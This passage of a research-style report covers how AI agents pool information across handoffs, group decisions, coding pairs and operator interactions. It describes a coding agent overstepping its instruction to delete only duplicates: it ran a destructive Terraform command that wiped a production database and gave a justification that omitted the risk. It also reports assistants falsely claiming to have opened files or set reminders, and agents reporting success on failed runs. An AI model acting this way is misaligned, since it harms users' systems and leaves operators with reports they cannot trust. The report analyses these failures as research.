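| What the new agent received besides the code | Tasks solved | Median number of events |
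|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 46.4% | 99 |
| The full trace | 52.5% | 41 |
| A free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Notes under fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 |

Giving the new agent any record of its predecessor's work roughly halved the work it had to do, because it did not have to find out what had already been tried. The effect on tasks solved was smaller, and for the two kinds of notes it was not statistically significant with this model. The full trace saved the most events but made the opening prompt about nine times as long as notes did. A trace can also contain passwords or other material that the new agent should not receive. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct at the interruption, so the new agent only had to avoid breaking it.

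Fixed headings did no better than free-form summaries in this test. Their advantage for an operator is that an empty heading shows what is missing. A record should cover the goal, the standing rules, the decisions made and the reasons for them, the sources with their versions, the unfinished actions and the unknowns. Here is a poor record for the timeout task:

> The timeouts are nearly done, with 22 of 30 services now at 60. Please finish the rest. Payments may need a sign-off at some point. The tests look fine.

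A good record takes longer to read but leaves much less to guess.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Set the timeout in all 30 services listed in services.txt to the maximum in limits.md. The task is complete when every file has that value and its tests pass. |
| Standing rules | STOP: "Ask before touching the payments service." The operator has not approved this edit, and only the operator can. Continue with the other services meanwhile. |
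| Decisions and reasons | Edited each service's own config.yaml and left the shared default alone, because other projects use it. |
| Sources | limits.md, version 8c41, read at 10:40: maximum 60. Full trace saved in run-17.log. |
| Unfinished actions | 22 services finished and tested. Search: edited, tests not run. Six not started: billing, catalogue, email, login, reports, stock. Payments: blocked. |
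| Unknowns | Whether running services pick up the new value without a restart. |

In the poor record, the payments rule becomes the kind of remark that Sun and colleagues studied. They also tested ways to repair such a handoff, using 64 weakened examples that led agents to take the forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. The rate fell to zero when they restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who can meet it and a permitted alternative. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, the rate was 7 per cent. In a related test, that instruction was enough by itself, while naming only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4 per cent. The entry for payments therefore begins with "STOP" and quotes the operator's words.

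KC and Budathoki told each new agent to treat the record as historical evidence and check the code before relying on it. The version number in the good record makes one such check easy. If a colleague has lowered the maximum to 45 since 10:40, limits.md no longer matches version 8c41, and the new agent can tell that the 22 finished services need changing again.

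## Why agents fail to pool what each one knows

When several agents make a decision together, each may have different evidence in its context, and none can tell what the others lack. The group may have every fact it needs and still choose wrongly because no agent mentioned the right ones in time.

### The hidden-profile task

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task. Everyone in a group receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and the group can identify the right option only by pooling these private facts. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

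Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave AI agents tasks of this kind in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose where people should evacuate to.

| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and its hotels have supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
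| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it has shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. Agents 1 and 2 must combine their facts to see that the bridge will probably flood, and agents 3 and 4 must combine theirs to see that fire has probably closed the tunnel. North Hill is the right answer because its driveway is still open.

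On three such tasks, people chose correctly 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion, 38.5 per cent after it, and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. For agents running GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 per cent. Discussion therefore closed about 54 per cent of the gap for people and 31 per cent for GPT-4.1.

One reason for the shortfall is that shared facts come up more often. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups discuss shared information far more than information only one member has. A small calculation shows how this can happen without any bias in the individual members. Suppose each of n agents mentions any fact it knows with probability p, independently of the others. Then

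P(a shared fact comes up) = 1 − (1 − p)^n, and

P(a private fact comes up) = p.

With four agents and p = 0.3, a given shared fact comes up 76 per cent of the time and a given private fact 30 per cent. The chance that all four private facts in the evacuation task come up is less than 1 per cent, and even with p = 0.9 it is only 66 per cent. Real agents respond to each other, so one agent's question can bring out another's private fact, but early agreement can also end the discussion before anyone asks.

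### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. Of those 200, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts but rarely solved when given only their own share.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, but scored about 98 per cent with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in a group than with all the facts. How well a model solved the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its groups would do.

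The transcripts suggest part of the reason. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out when information was new to them and asked for facts that might be missing. Weaker groups agreed on an option before the private facts had come up.

Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 per cent after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3 per cent after 20. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, often only five tasks per size, and groups of six gained more than groups of five. The results therefore don't give a reliable estimate of the effect of each added agent.

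Telling one agent to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three original tasks from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. An instruction to play devil's advocate can therefore disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well.

The models in HiddenBench date from 2025 or earlier. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents running newer models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5) did better on a different task. Each agent had seen only some of an object's moves, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. When all the agents were honest, most of the group reached the right answer in 72.5 per cent of runs. But every agent gave testimony before the discussion began, which made it easier to decide what to mention.

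### Failing to share a fact and failing to find it

In HiddenBench, each agent receives its private facts as short statements, but in ordinary work an agent may have a long file in its context and overlook the line that another agent needs. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from the failure to share information, using problems based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and code.

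They first identified the pivotal facts for each problem, which together are enough to support the answer but are not enough if any one is missing. In the free-shipping example, these might be the threshold of 50 in a configuration file and a customer's order total of 60 in a sales log. They then tested models with the same facts in three conditions.

| Condition | What the agents would receive in the example | Average fall in success from the row above |
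|---|---|---:|
| One agent with all the pivotal facts | One agent gets both lines | |
| Several agents with the pivotal facts | One agent gets the threshold line and another gets the order line | 22.9 points |
| Several agents with the source material | One agent gets the whole configuration file and another gets the whole sales log | 19.9 points |

Park and colleagues call the first drop in success the communication gap and the second the retrieval gap. Averaged over eight models on 341 problems from 12 collections, the two gaps add up to 42.8 percentage points. Both group conditions used the same communication method, in which a coordinator chose which agent to question next and made the final decision.

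The gaps measure slightly more than their names suggest. The communication gap includes cases where a group receives the pivotal facts directly but fails because the coordinator combines the messages badly. Source material can lower success both by hiding the fact agents need and by giving them irrelevant things to say.

The coordinator's questions can keep facts out of the discussion. In Park and colleagues' tests on 59 financial problems, when an agent had several pivotal facts, the coordinator often asked about only one. When each agent had one pivotal fact, the success rate was 17.8 points higher if every agent responded to the whole problem in turn than if the coordinator asked questions. The advantage grew to 31.4 points when one agent had most of the facts, but this increase disappeared when the researchers replaced the specific questions with a simple invitation to contribute.

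A lead agent can cause the same loss by asking a subagent, "What is the shipping threshold?" The subagent may answer correctly but leave out a line in the file saying that the threshold does not apply to heavy goods. The lead agent would do better to also ask for anything else in the file that could change the answer.

Agents also did worse when their messages had to be very short. For GPT-5.5 on two collections of legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. The agents needed enough room to state the evidence, but raising the limit further to 256 tokens brought no gain.

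### How a conclusion can lose the evidence

An agent that reports only its conclusion may leave out what another agent needs to reach the right answer. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents checking whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely and the delivery is independent of the order, each agent correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance of a match. The agents still can't tell whether the connector is right after exchanging these estimates, but they could if they exchanged the types instead.

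Chu and Shen measure how much the estimates leave out by comparing the best predictions possible with and without the underlying evidence:

information loss = R(reports) − R(all evidence).

R is the lowest expected log loss achievable with the given information. The log loss of a prediction is −log(q), where q is the probability it gave to what happened, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. In the connector example, the best prediction from the two estimates is 50 per cent, so R(reports) = log 2, or about 0.69. Knowing both connector types makes a certain prediction possible, so R(all evidence) = 0. The reports contain none of the information the agents had about the match, even though both estimates were accurate.

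Sharing probability estimates works better when each agent has separate evidence about the same thing. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and two agents each read a different, independent sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If both sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70 per cent chance of a fault. The combined probability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84 per cent, which the agents can calculate without exchanging the readings. If both agents have also seen the same inspection report, the calculation must count that report only once.

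Chu and Shen tested a harder version of the connector task, with capacity and temperature requirements as well as connector types. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying specifications did so in all 60. The main models were two versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the cases were artificial. But the estimates in the connector example don't include the connector types, so even a stronger model could not recover the types from them.

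An agent can better choose what to send if the other agent first asks a question. In another task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual. When the second agent had to send manual entries without knowing the code, within a limit of 64 tokens, the pair answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the first agent sent the code beforehand, they answered all 100. Asking gave no advantage when a compact encoding fitted the whole manual into one message. It also didn't help when the question was incomplete. A small Gemma model left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than when it received entries without asking.

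### Correct answers with errors left behind

A group can answer correctly and still leave false information for later agents to use. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two groups correctly answer a question about the north side of a disaster area, but only one has found and removed a false claim about the east side. The other group still has the false claim, and the error shows only when someone asks about the east.

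Wan and colleagues tested seven models in two healthcare settings and one disaster-response setting. Each agent had different evidence, one agent's evidence was misleading, and the group's shared information contained false facts. They measured whether the group could identify the unreliable agent, end up with an accurate record, and answer the current question correctly.

| Measure | Average score |
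|---|---:|
| Identifying the unreliable agent | 14.3% |
| Keeping true facts and removing false ones | 43.1% |
| Answering the current question | 64.7% |

GPT-5 answered 86.2 per cent of the questions correctly in one healthcare setting but scored 33.2 per cent on the accuracy of its record. The true information shared at the start was enough to answer those questions, so a high score on them does not show that the agents pooled their private facts.

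Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it among agents lowered the record's score in a separate comparison by about 34 per cent relative to having complete information. Scores on the questions fell by only 7 and 12 per cent in the two settings compared. When the researchers asked for broader treatment plans, 43 per cent of the plans based on records with remaining errors were inconsistent with those based on the correct record. Checking only the first answer would have missed these errors.

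The proposed remedy, ReGround, looks for conflicts between the agents' evidence, checks each shared fact against the sources it judges reliable, and then answers from the corrected record. It improved all three measures for every model and setting. However, its method for finding an unreliable agent suits a test with exactly one, and the operator of a real group would not know how many there were.

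### Two coding agents on the same code

Coding agents also have to keep track of what their partners are changing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature. The two features were compatible, but in most cases they affected overlapping code. For example, one agent might add backups to the code that saves data while the other changes how that code handles images.

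Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and worked in a separate copy of the project. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the partner's next input. At the end, software merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features, and a pair succeeded only if every test passed.

In the January 2026 preprint, pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The preprint's summary gives a smaller average fall of 30 per cent across all five models. That average includes two Qwen models that did poorly even when working alone, so their success rates had less room to fall.

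The version of *CooperBench* for the COLM conference in October 2026 reports an average fall of at least 30 per cent. An earlier workshop version lists 600 tasks instead of 652. The results below on messages, group size and causes of failure come from the January preprint.

Letting agents message each other significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but did not significantly improve any model's success rate. Agents could avoid editing the same lines and still make incompatible assumptions about how the program should work. They spent up to 20 per cent of their actions communicating, often repeating updates or leaving direct questions unanswered.

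In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each extra agent brings another feature that must work, some decline is expected even without coordination problems. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The observed decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other's work.

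In the later version, Khatua and colleagues found that the best models failed about half the time as a pair, even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Weak coding skills therefore don't explain all the failures. Pairs of human developers completed 9 out of 10 tasks under the same restrictions, while agents completed 3 out of 10, so dividing the work did not make the tasks impossible.

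### Wrong expectations about a partner

The researchers read the traces of 50 failed attempts from the January tests to find out why the pairs failed. They attributed 42 per cent of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32 per cent to broken or unverifiable commitments, and 26 per cent to poor communication. These are judgements about a small sample, so the exact shares are uncertain.

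A failure counts as a wrong expectation when one agent has clearly explained what it is doing, but the other acts as if that work will not happen. In one case, an agent said it would add a registry of filters to a file. Its partner said it would call the new registry but then edited the same file as if the registry would not be there. The merge failed even though the agents had told each other their plans.

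Giving an agent its partner's plan is therefore not enough. As in the earlier cases, the model had a fact in its context but did not use it, though here the fact was about another agent's work. The agent has to work out how its partner's change affects its own code and keep that in mind while editing. It also cannot check whether the partner has kept a promise, because the two work in separate copies of the code.

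Khatua and colleagues suggest that training models to distrust claims they cannot verify may make it harder for agents to pool what they know, but they did not test this. In one of their successful examples, an agent announced that it would edit lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert its own code after them, so each knew exactly what the other would change. Such agreements were rare, and the low success rates support Cognition's later practice of letting only one agent make changes.

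### Whether agents should share everything

The obvious remedy is for every agent to share all its information before the group decides. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 HiddenBench tasks, using software to add each agent's full information to its first message. They compared this with ordinary discussion, a "secretary" agent that summarised each round, and a short structured exchange.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
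|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Automatic sharing of all facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Automatic sharing nearly eliminated the failures, which shows that the agents could usually combine the facts once they had them. But the scores for ordinary discussion are surprisingly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 per cent on the full benchmark, so the table probably overstates how much the other methods would improve results on a typical task.

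Asking agents to share was much less effective than having the software share the information for them. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 per cent with ordinary instructions, 36.7 per cent when told that the agents had different information, and 46.7 per cent when told to share everything. Even when told to share, each agent still decides what to mention and when, so it can leave out important facts.

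Sharing everything is also easier in HiddenBench than in most real work, because each task contains only a handful of short facts. Irrelevant messages greatly reduced performance in TeamGym, where Park and colleagues gave some agents the pivotal facts of 44 tax problems directly and gave others long source material but no pivotal facts. When all the agents replied at once, the group succeeded in 21.2 per cent of runs. Removing the messages from agents without pivotal facts raised this to 68.9 per cent. The useful evidence was the same, so the extra messages had misled or distracted the model making the final decision.

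A complete message can also be hard to use. When Chu and Shen compressed a manual of 1,024 entries into one message, the larger Qwen model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when the other agent asked for the entry first, and that exchange used a quarter of the message allowance. The model also answered all 25 from the full manual once it had more room to reason, so sending everything left the receiving agent to pick out the right entry.

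Sharing spreads false information as well as true. In the test where agents worked out an object's final location, the rate of correct majorities fell from 72.5 to 14.2 per cent when one agent lied. The liar had seen the final location, so the group also lost a key witness's truthful account. Still, other agents repeated the false claim, and it kept spreading after the liar left the discussion.

In tasks like those in CooperBench, sharing everything at the start leaves out decisions that agents make later, as in Cognition's Flappy Bird example. Agents therefore need to tell each other when their plans change and check that their work still fits together.

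The structured exchange in the table brings private facts into the discussion without requiring agents to send everything they have. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

Babu and colleagues take a more flexible approach in Consilience, where software chooses what kind of contribution the group needs next and which agent should make it. When the group lacks evidence, the software prompts the agent that has spoken least to share a relevant fact it has not yet mentioned. They report better accuracy than fixed or unstructured discussion across 12 models. The method requires more computation because it can try several possible next messages before choosing one.

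Training may also improve how agents share information. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding it only for the quality of the group's final answers. On 40 new financial problems, its average score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 per cent, and the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 per cent. On these problems, however, the extra participation did not bring out more of the pivotal facts, so an operator cannot assume that agents have pooled what they know just because all of them spoke.

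## How operators misjudge what an agent knows

An operator and an agent also need to pool what they know, and the operator uses a mental model of the agent to decide what to tell it. Psychologists and engineers studied how people form and lose track of such models long before language models existed. Their work explains several of the mistakes operators make.

### Common ground

Common ground is what people in a conversation know, believe and assume together. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that saying something does not by itself add it to the common ground. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Both can assume that she understood the question only after this exchange. A contribution therefore has two phases, in which Alan presents something and Barbara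 accepts it by giving evidence that she has understood. They continue until both believe she has understood well enough for their current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

People need more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man meeting a friend at a restaurant, who needs less evidence that the friend has understood if he will be at the bar anyway and punctuality doesn't matter. By the same reasoning, an operator should want stronger evidence that an agent has taken in "ask before touching the payments service" than a preferred date format.

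According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than just waiting for signs of a misunderstanding. This evidence most often takes the forms below. An agent produces something similar to each form, but the operator learns less from it.

| Evidence between people | Nearest equivalent from an agent | What the operator still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" | "Understood, I will ask first" | Whether the instruction will still be in the context an hour later |
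| A relevant next turn, such as an answer to the question | A fitting reply or action | Whether the reply rests on the source or on a guess |
| Continued attention, such as eye contact | A steady flow of messages and tool calls | Whether the operator's latest message has reached the model |

Operators can easily misread a relevant reply as evidence that an agent has seen the material. A person who answers a question sensibly has almost certainly heard and understood it, but a language model can write a sensible summary of a web page it has never opened by inferring plausible contents from the address and the request.

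Common ground between people also tends to last, whereas compaction can remove an instruction that the agent acknowledged earlier. The operator remembers the acknowledgement and may get no sign that the instruction is gone. Repetition is better evidence than acknowledgement, as when one of Clark and Brennan's speakers confirms a book number by saying "F six two" back. An operator can check whether an agent currently has the rule about approvals by asking which services need approval, as long as the question does not contain the answer.

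### Situation awareness and mode confusion

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of a changing system. Mica Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Missing a fact distorts both the understanding and the prediction. In the timeout task, an operator who does not notice that a colleague has edited limits.md will read "22 of 30 services finished" as good news and expect the other eight to be correct too.

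Endsley's account applies to supervising agents, but operators have less reliable information than pilots. A pilot can check the altitude on an altimeter without relying on the autopilot's report, while an operator often learns what an agent has done from the agent's own report. In Xu and colleagues' calendar tests, the agent reported success at the end of nearly every failed run.

Pilots can lose track of what their automation is doing. Suppose a cockpit dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A pilot who enters a number meant for one mode while the other is active gets a very different descent. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that suits one configuration of a device, taken when the device is in another. The error happens only when the user has lost track of the configuration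 and the system responds to the same input differently in each one.

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* that flexible automation makes new demands on the person supervising it, who must choose a suitable mode, then keep track of which mode the system is in and what it is doing. They draw on studies of pilots in airliners with computerised cockpits. A 1993 NASA report by Sarter and Woods includes an experiment on how pilots understood one cockpit computer, the flight management system, and how aware they were of what it was doing.

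An agent's context can act like a cockpit mode, changing the effect of the same instruction. "Continue" is safe while the context contains a rule to ask before deleting, but becomes dangerous if compaction removes that rule. Pilots can learn a cockpit's fixed list of modes in training, but operators have no complete list to learn because the contents of a context vary without limit. A model may also act differently on two runs with the same context.

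### The DataTalks.Club incident

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live systems behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. The deleted systems included a database with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The owner, Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

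Grigorev managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages. The "plan" command compares the configuration with that file, "apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" deletes the resources listed in the file. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything from scratch, even if the systems are already running.

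The agent had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev put both in one Terraform setup, which he thought would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

The table covers the evening from that point on. The entries for the agent are based on Grigorev's description and the messages he quotes, and some entries for the state file follow from how Terraform works.

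| Stage | What Grigorev believed | What the agent had or did | What the state file listed | What the AWS account contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment starts, about 10 pm | Terraform has its record of the live systems | It has the configuration for both projects | Nothing, because the file is missing | The live systems |
| He cancels the deployment | The record is missing, and some duplicates now exist | It has explained that Terraform found no existing systems | The duplicates | The live systems and the duplicates |
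| Cleanup with AWS's command-line tool | The agent is deleting only duplicates and will soon finish | It has an instruction to delete only duplicates and has reported identifying them | The duplicates | The live systems and the remaining duplicates |
| He supplies an archive from the old computer | The agent will use it for comparison | It unpacks the archive, which replaces the state file | The live systems | No change |
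| The agent runs "destroy", about 11 pm | The command will remove only the duplicates | It has argued that Terraform should remove what Terraform created | The live systems, until the command removes them | The live systems and their snapshots disappear |
| He looks for a backup | Last night's snapshot will be there | It has reported that the database is gone | No longer relevant | No snapshot that he can see |

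Grigorev's first wrong belief was about where Terraform's state file was. He writes in one place that he forgot to use the file, and in another that he had assumed it was already in remote storage. In either case, he expected Terraform to account for systems it had no record of.

He caught this mistake himself. When the agent ran "apply", he saw a long list of resources that Terraform was about to create. Because he knew independently that most of them already existed, he stopped to ask why.

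During the cleanup, the operator had less information. The agent reported that it had found the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. He fetched the archive from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He thought the cleanup was finished by then, but it was still under way.

The decisive error concerned the archive, which Grigorev thought of as a document to consult. When the agent unpacked it, the old state file replaced the current one, so Terraform's record now listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice this change. In Endsley's terms, he missed a fact, which made his understanding and prediction wrong.

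The agent then said that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would use "destroy" instead. It argued that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. This made sense for the duplicates, and an hour earlier it would have been a fair description of what the command would do. Grigorev found the argument logical and let the agent go ahead. Neither he nor the agent accounted for what the state file now contained.

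This was a mode error in which the state file acted as the mode, determining whether "destroy" would delete the duplicates or the course platform. Grigorev's timeline also describes an auto-approved command, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to confirm the deletion.

It is unclear whether the agent lacked the crucial fact or failed to use it. Its context must have contained the command that unpacked the archive, but it may never have read the list inside. It did have the instruction to delete only duplicates, unless the harness had removed that instruction from its context. A careful agent would have checked the list before deleting anything on it.

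### Recovery and blame

Grigorev found the platform down and opened the AWS console. The database was gone, along with the private network, the servers and the load balancers that distribute traffic among them. He expected to find the snapshot that AWS made every night at 2 am. He could see in the event log that AWS had made it, but he could not open it. He had also been wrong about the backups, because AWS had deleted the automated snapshots together with the database.

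Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. Support staff replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that his console did not show. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and all the homework was visible again. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Without the snapshot, he could have planned a partial recovery for the current course, but the records of older courses would have been lost for good.

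"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He says he relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup, and had made the database too easy to delete. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage so it no longer depends on one laptop, and added separate backups and protection against deletion.

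He accepted responsibility, but that does not settle what caused the deletion. He had overruled the agent's good advice at the start. The agent then chose a command that could delete far more than he had asked it to, and the reason it gave him left out the main risk. A mode error requires a contribution from both the person and the agent, so an explanation that blames only one of them is incomplete.

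### What users think an assistant can do

Grigorev knew his own systems but lost track of one file, while some users make a more basic mistake about what the assistant can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot in those conversations ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run code or recall earlier sessions, so the researchers knew that any request relying on those abilities rested on a false assumption.

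They started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Language models screened these for eight kinds of false assumption, and a researcher read every flagged conversation. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of those contained at least one false assumption. The four most common kinds appear below. The last column uses internet addresses as a rough stand-in for users.

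| What the user appeared to expect | Conversations | Assistant explicitly said it could not do something | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening a link or other web resource | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text result | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

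The assistant often replied as if it had the missing ability. In one conversation it claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub. In another it told a user that it had set a reminder to call someone in two days. These replies were what Clark and Brennan call relevant next turns. Between people, they would have been good evidence that the listener had done what the speaker asked.

Users can easily tell when a picture is missing, but an invented summary of a web page looks much like a real one. In one case a user asked for code to analyse a dataset at a given address. The assistant guessed the column names, and when the code failed, it told the user to check that the columns existed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that obvious failures correct people's beliefs, which would explain why nobody asked for a picture in more than one conversation. But people may also stop using the assistant after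 an obvious failure, and the data would not show what they did next. The researchers' labelling rules also made refusals look more common for every kind in the table except opening links.

The rarer mistakes more closely resemble the problems of a long agent session. In eight conversations, the user expected the assistant to remember an earlier one. One user, who returned with "code that you and i were working on earlier", kept insisting that the assistant already had the script. In five others, the user typed "clear" or something similar to reset the conversation. The assistant never told them the command didn't exist, so some may have thought it had forgotten messages that were still in its context.

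### What conversation logs cannot reveal

A log records what a user asked, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed. The user may have been testing the chatbot's limits or pasting in homework without thinking about what it could do. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped to study more kinds of misconception but dropped those they could not identify reliably. For example, a user who asks whether some code will "work" may expect the assistant to run it or may only want an opinion.

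In an early round, four sets of labels for the same conversations agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With fewer categories and clearer rules, agreement among three researchers reached 0.72 after discussion. The 450 conversations don't show how common misconceptions are, because the screening missed some misconceptions and nobody read the conversations it did not select.

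Logs are least useful for identifying the mistake that matters most to operators, which is wrongly assuming that an agent still has an instruction. An operator who assumes this says nothing about the instruction, so the log doesn't show whether the assumption is right. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found too little evidence to classify beliefs about the context window.

The specific mistakes also go out of date quickly. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so the same requests would often be reasonable today. But these abilities depend on the provider's setup as well as the model, so two products with similar chat windows can differ in what they can open, run or remember.

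### What users think memory is

Interviews can reveal beliefs that logs don't record. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. Two researchers tested their agreement on a fifth of the data, found it was close, and then grouped the answers into themes.

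Some participants thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought the company trained the model further on their conversations, so that what they typed became part of the model. A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, thought a process accumulated, summarised or selected information from the conversation. Many, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they didn't know how memory worked.

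The idea that the system selects information comes closest to how stored memory works. One participant said the system extracts points from a conversation and puts them in a separate memory, which is roughly what systems such as CUPMEM do. The belief that memory ends with the conversation describes an ordinary context well, but it is wrong once the harness can save notes and reload them.

Some participants acted on these beliefs by opening a new chat when the assistant was stuck on a bad instruction. That removes the old conversation from the context, but the harness may bring the instruction back if the memory feature has saved it. The belief about training could lead an operator to correct an agent once and wrongly assume that every later session has learned the correction.

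Interviews with eighteen young, mostly university-educated people can show the range of beliefs but not how common each one is. The interviews also focused on privacy, so they contain little about how misunderstanding an assistant's memory affects people's work with it.

### Developers working with an agent

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed 19 Microsoft developers using an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work on 33 open issues in software projects they had already contributed to. The researchers recorded the screen while the developers thought aloud and sent the agent 269 prompts. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29.

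The developers often knew things the agent did not. One saw that a set of tests was taking unusually long and realised from experience that they were failing. Instead of telling the agent, the developer worked on the issue by hand while the agent found out for itself. In another session, the developer doubted the agent's explanation of the code because it contradicted a maintainer's comments on the issue.

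Developers included their own knowledge of the project in 49 per cent of prompts asking for new code and 65 per cent of those asking for a correction. The agent therefore received some of that knowledge only after it had made a mistake. Developers resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied such knowledge and 2 of the 7 where they did not.

Developers sometimes leave out information even when they do not assume the agent already has it. Kumar and colleagues point out that people cannot easily foresee which facts will matter, and that writing them all down in advance is tedious. This may be why developers who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time succeeded on 83 per cent of issues, compared with 38 per cent for those who handed over the whole description at once. But the sample is small and developers chose their own approach, so differences between the issues or the people could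 explain part of the gap.

Most developers watched the agent closely, following its steps live after 84 per cent of prompts. They went back to examine how it had gathered its context after only 7 per cent of its responses. Kumar and colleagues conclude that watching was usually enough for developers to understand the agent's steps. Watching is better at revealing which files an agent opened than which relevant files it never looked for.

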